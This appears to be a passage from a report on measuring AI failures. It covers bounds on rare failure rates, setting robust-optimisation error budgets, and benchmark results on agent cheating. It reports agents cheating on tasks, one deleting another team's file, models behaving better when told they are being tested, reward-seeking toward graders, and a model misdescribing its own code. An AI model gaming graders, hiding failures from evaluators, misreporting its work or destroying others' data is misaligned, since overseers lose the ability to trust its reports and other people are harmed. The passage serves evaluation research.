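User outcomes can also miss harm to other people. In Dragan's restaurant example, the user with the stolen reservation enjoys dinner, so the trial counts it as a success. If developers train on outcomes, the recorded outcome becomes another proxy.

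### Failures too rare to see

All four instruments have trouble with rare failures. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 randomly chosen responses and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000. Setting it equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%.

If n checks find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 clean checks, a service that gives ten million responses a day could still produce up to 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean checks.

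The calculation assumes that the checkers catch every failure. In the worst case that Wen and colleagues report, raters approved 70.2% of the wrong answers after training and so caught only 29.8%. With checkers like these, 1,000 clean checks give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.0% instead of 0.3%.

A bound of 0.3% on the failure rate may be reassuring if failures are mild, but not if they are severe. If an ordinary response is worth 1 unit more than before and each failure reduces value by 1,000 units, a 0.3% failure rate means an average loss of 3 units per response, which is more than the gain. In that case, a sample without failures cannot establish that the new policy is better.

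Searching for failures, for example by training a second model to provoke them, finds them faster. But the prompts come from the search rather than from users, so the share that produce failures is not the failure rate users will experience.

### Setting δ before the errors appear

Robust optimisation requires the developer to measure the reward model's error before training. The budget δ must cover errors on the trained policy's responses, but those responses do not exist yet and depend partly on δ. The developer can only study the initial policy, whose responses are usually the most similar to the reward model's training data.

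In the example at the start of this section, the average error on π₀'s responses is 0.05. If the developer uses this as the budget, the DRO policy always gives C and its disappointment is 5, a hundred times that average error.

Measuring again after training helps, but the new measurement can be misread. If the developer raises δ to 5, the DRO policy gives C no more than half the time, and average disappointment falls to 2.5 or less. It falls because the cautious policy avoids some of the reward model's worst error, although the reward model is no more accurate than before. If the developer concludes from the drop that δ was too large and lowers it to 2.5, the policy goes back to always giving C.

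The bound δ limits the total error over all possible responses, whereas the developer measures an average over one policy's responses. Nobody can measure the total directly, since it includes responses that no one has sampled. Formulas that estimate the bias of an optimised decision don't help either, because they need a known cost function.

Wang and colleagues' growing budget allows for errors that appear during training, but the developer has to know how fast error grows as the policy drifts. That rate depends on which responses the policy moves towards, which is hard to predict from the initial policy.

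A developer can reduce the circularity by training in short stages. After each stage, people judge a sample of the new responses, and the developer raises δ if the errors are larger than expected. Small errors under a cautious policy should not be a reason to lower δ. Errors from earlier models can provide a starting value for δ. Both methods assume that the next errors will resemble the previous ones, which is least likely when a model finds a new way to exploit its reward.

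### Do fewer visible failures mean a smaller gap?

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan released results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

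These figures compare companies more than generations of models. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier British tests showed no clear trend. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, and the difference between the last two is well within sampling error.

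A lower rate of visible failures can mean that a model fails less often or that the test catches fewer of its failures. If a model cheats in 10% of runs and the test catches 80% of the cases, the visible rate is 8%. If a new model cheats just as often but the test catches only 40%, the visible rate falls to 4%. This could apply to GPT-6 Astra, because Transformer reports that OpenAI found it much harder to monitor than earlier models and remarkably aware of being evaluated. The improvement may still be real, but the number of flags is harder to interpret.

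A model may also behave well because it expects to be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to test for this. The paper defines reward-seeking as basing one's behaviour on what one believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards helpfulness, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that aims to help users, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

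The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain way of writing loops in code and that the developer prefers another. For the other copy, they implied the reverse. The researchers then measured

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the first style) − (how often the second copy uses it).

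If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer has a negative gap. To check the method, the researchers measured the gap in an open model before and after training it to exploit its rewards. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

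They then studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed only at capability. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed comparatively flat. In tests of honesty, whether the model broke a promise to finish a task also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded late in training than earlier.

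These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the result is weak evidence of how common reward-seeking is in the models that Gray Swan tested. But the two findings are compatible. A reward-seeking model would cheat less if it came to believe that graders punish cheating, so it would show fewer visible failures while still pursuing the grader's approval. The gap could then reopen wherever the model expected no grading, or a grader with different preferences.

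A small experiment on Anthropic's models illustrates the difference. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task in which models tended to cheat, to tell them the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

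The newer model cheated less whether or not the prompt announced a test, so at least part of the improvement does not depend on the announcement. But the improvement was 46 percentage points with the announcement and 23 points without it. The post describes its findings as very tentative, and the table covers a single task.

The post also describes how easily a reviewer can miss cheating. The author at first thought the automatic graders had flagged some runs by mistake, because the model's explanation of its solution sounded right. On closer inspection, the numbers in that explanation differed from those in the model's code.

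If one model shows fewer failures than another in testing, that is some evidence that its gap is smaller. The evidence is stronger if the test is equally good at catching both models' failures. Developers can also check whether a model behaves differently when told it is being graded. If it does, the failure rate measured without any mention of a test is the better guide to ordinary use. Even that rate may understate failures in ordinary use, because a model can infer that it is being tested without being told.
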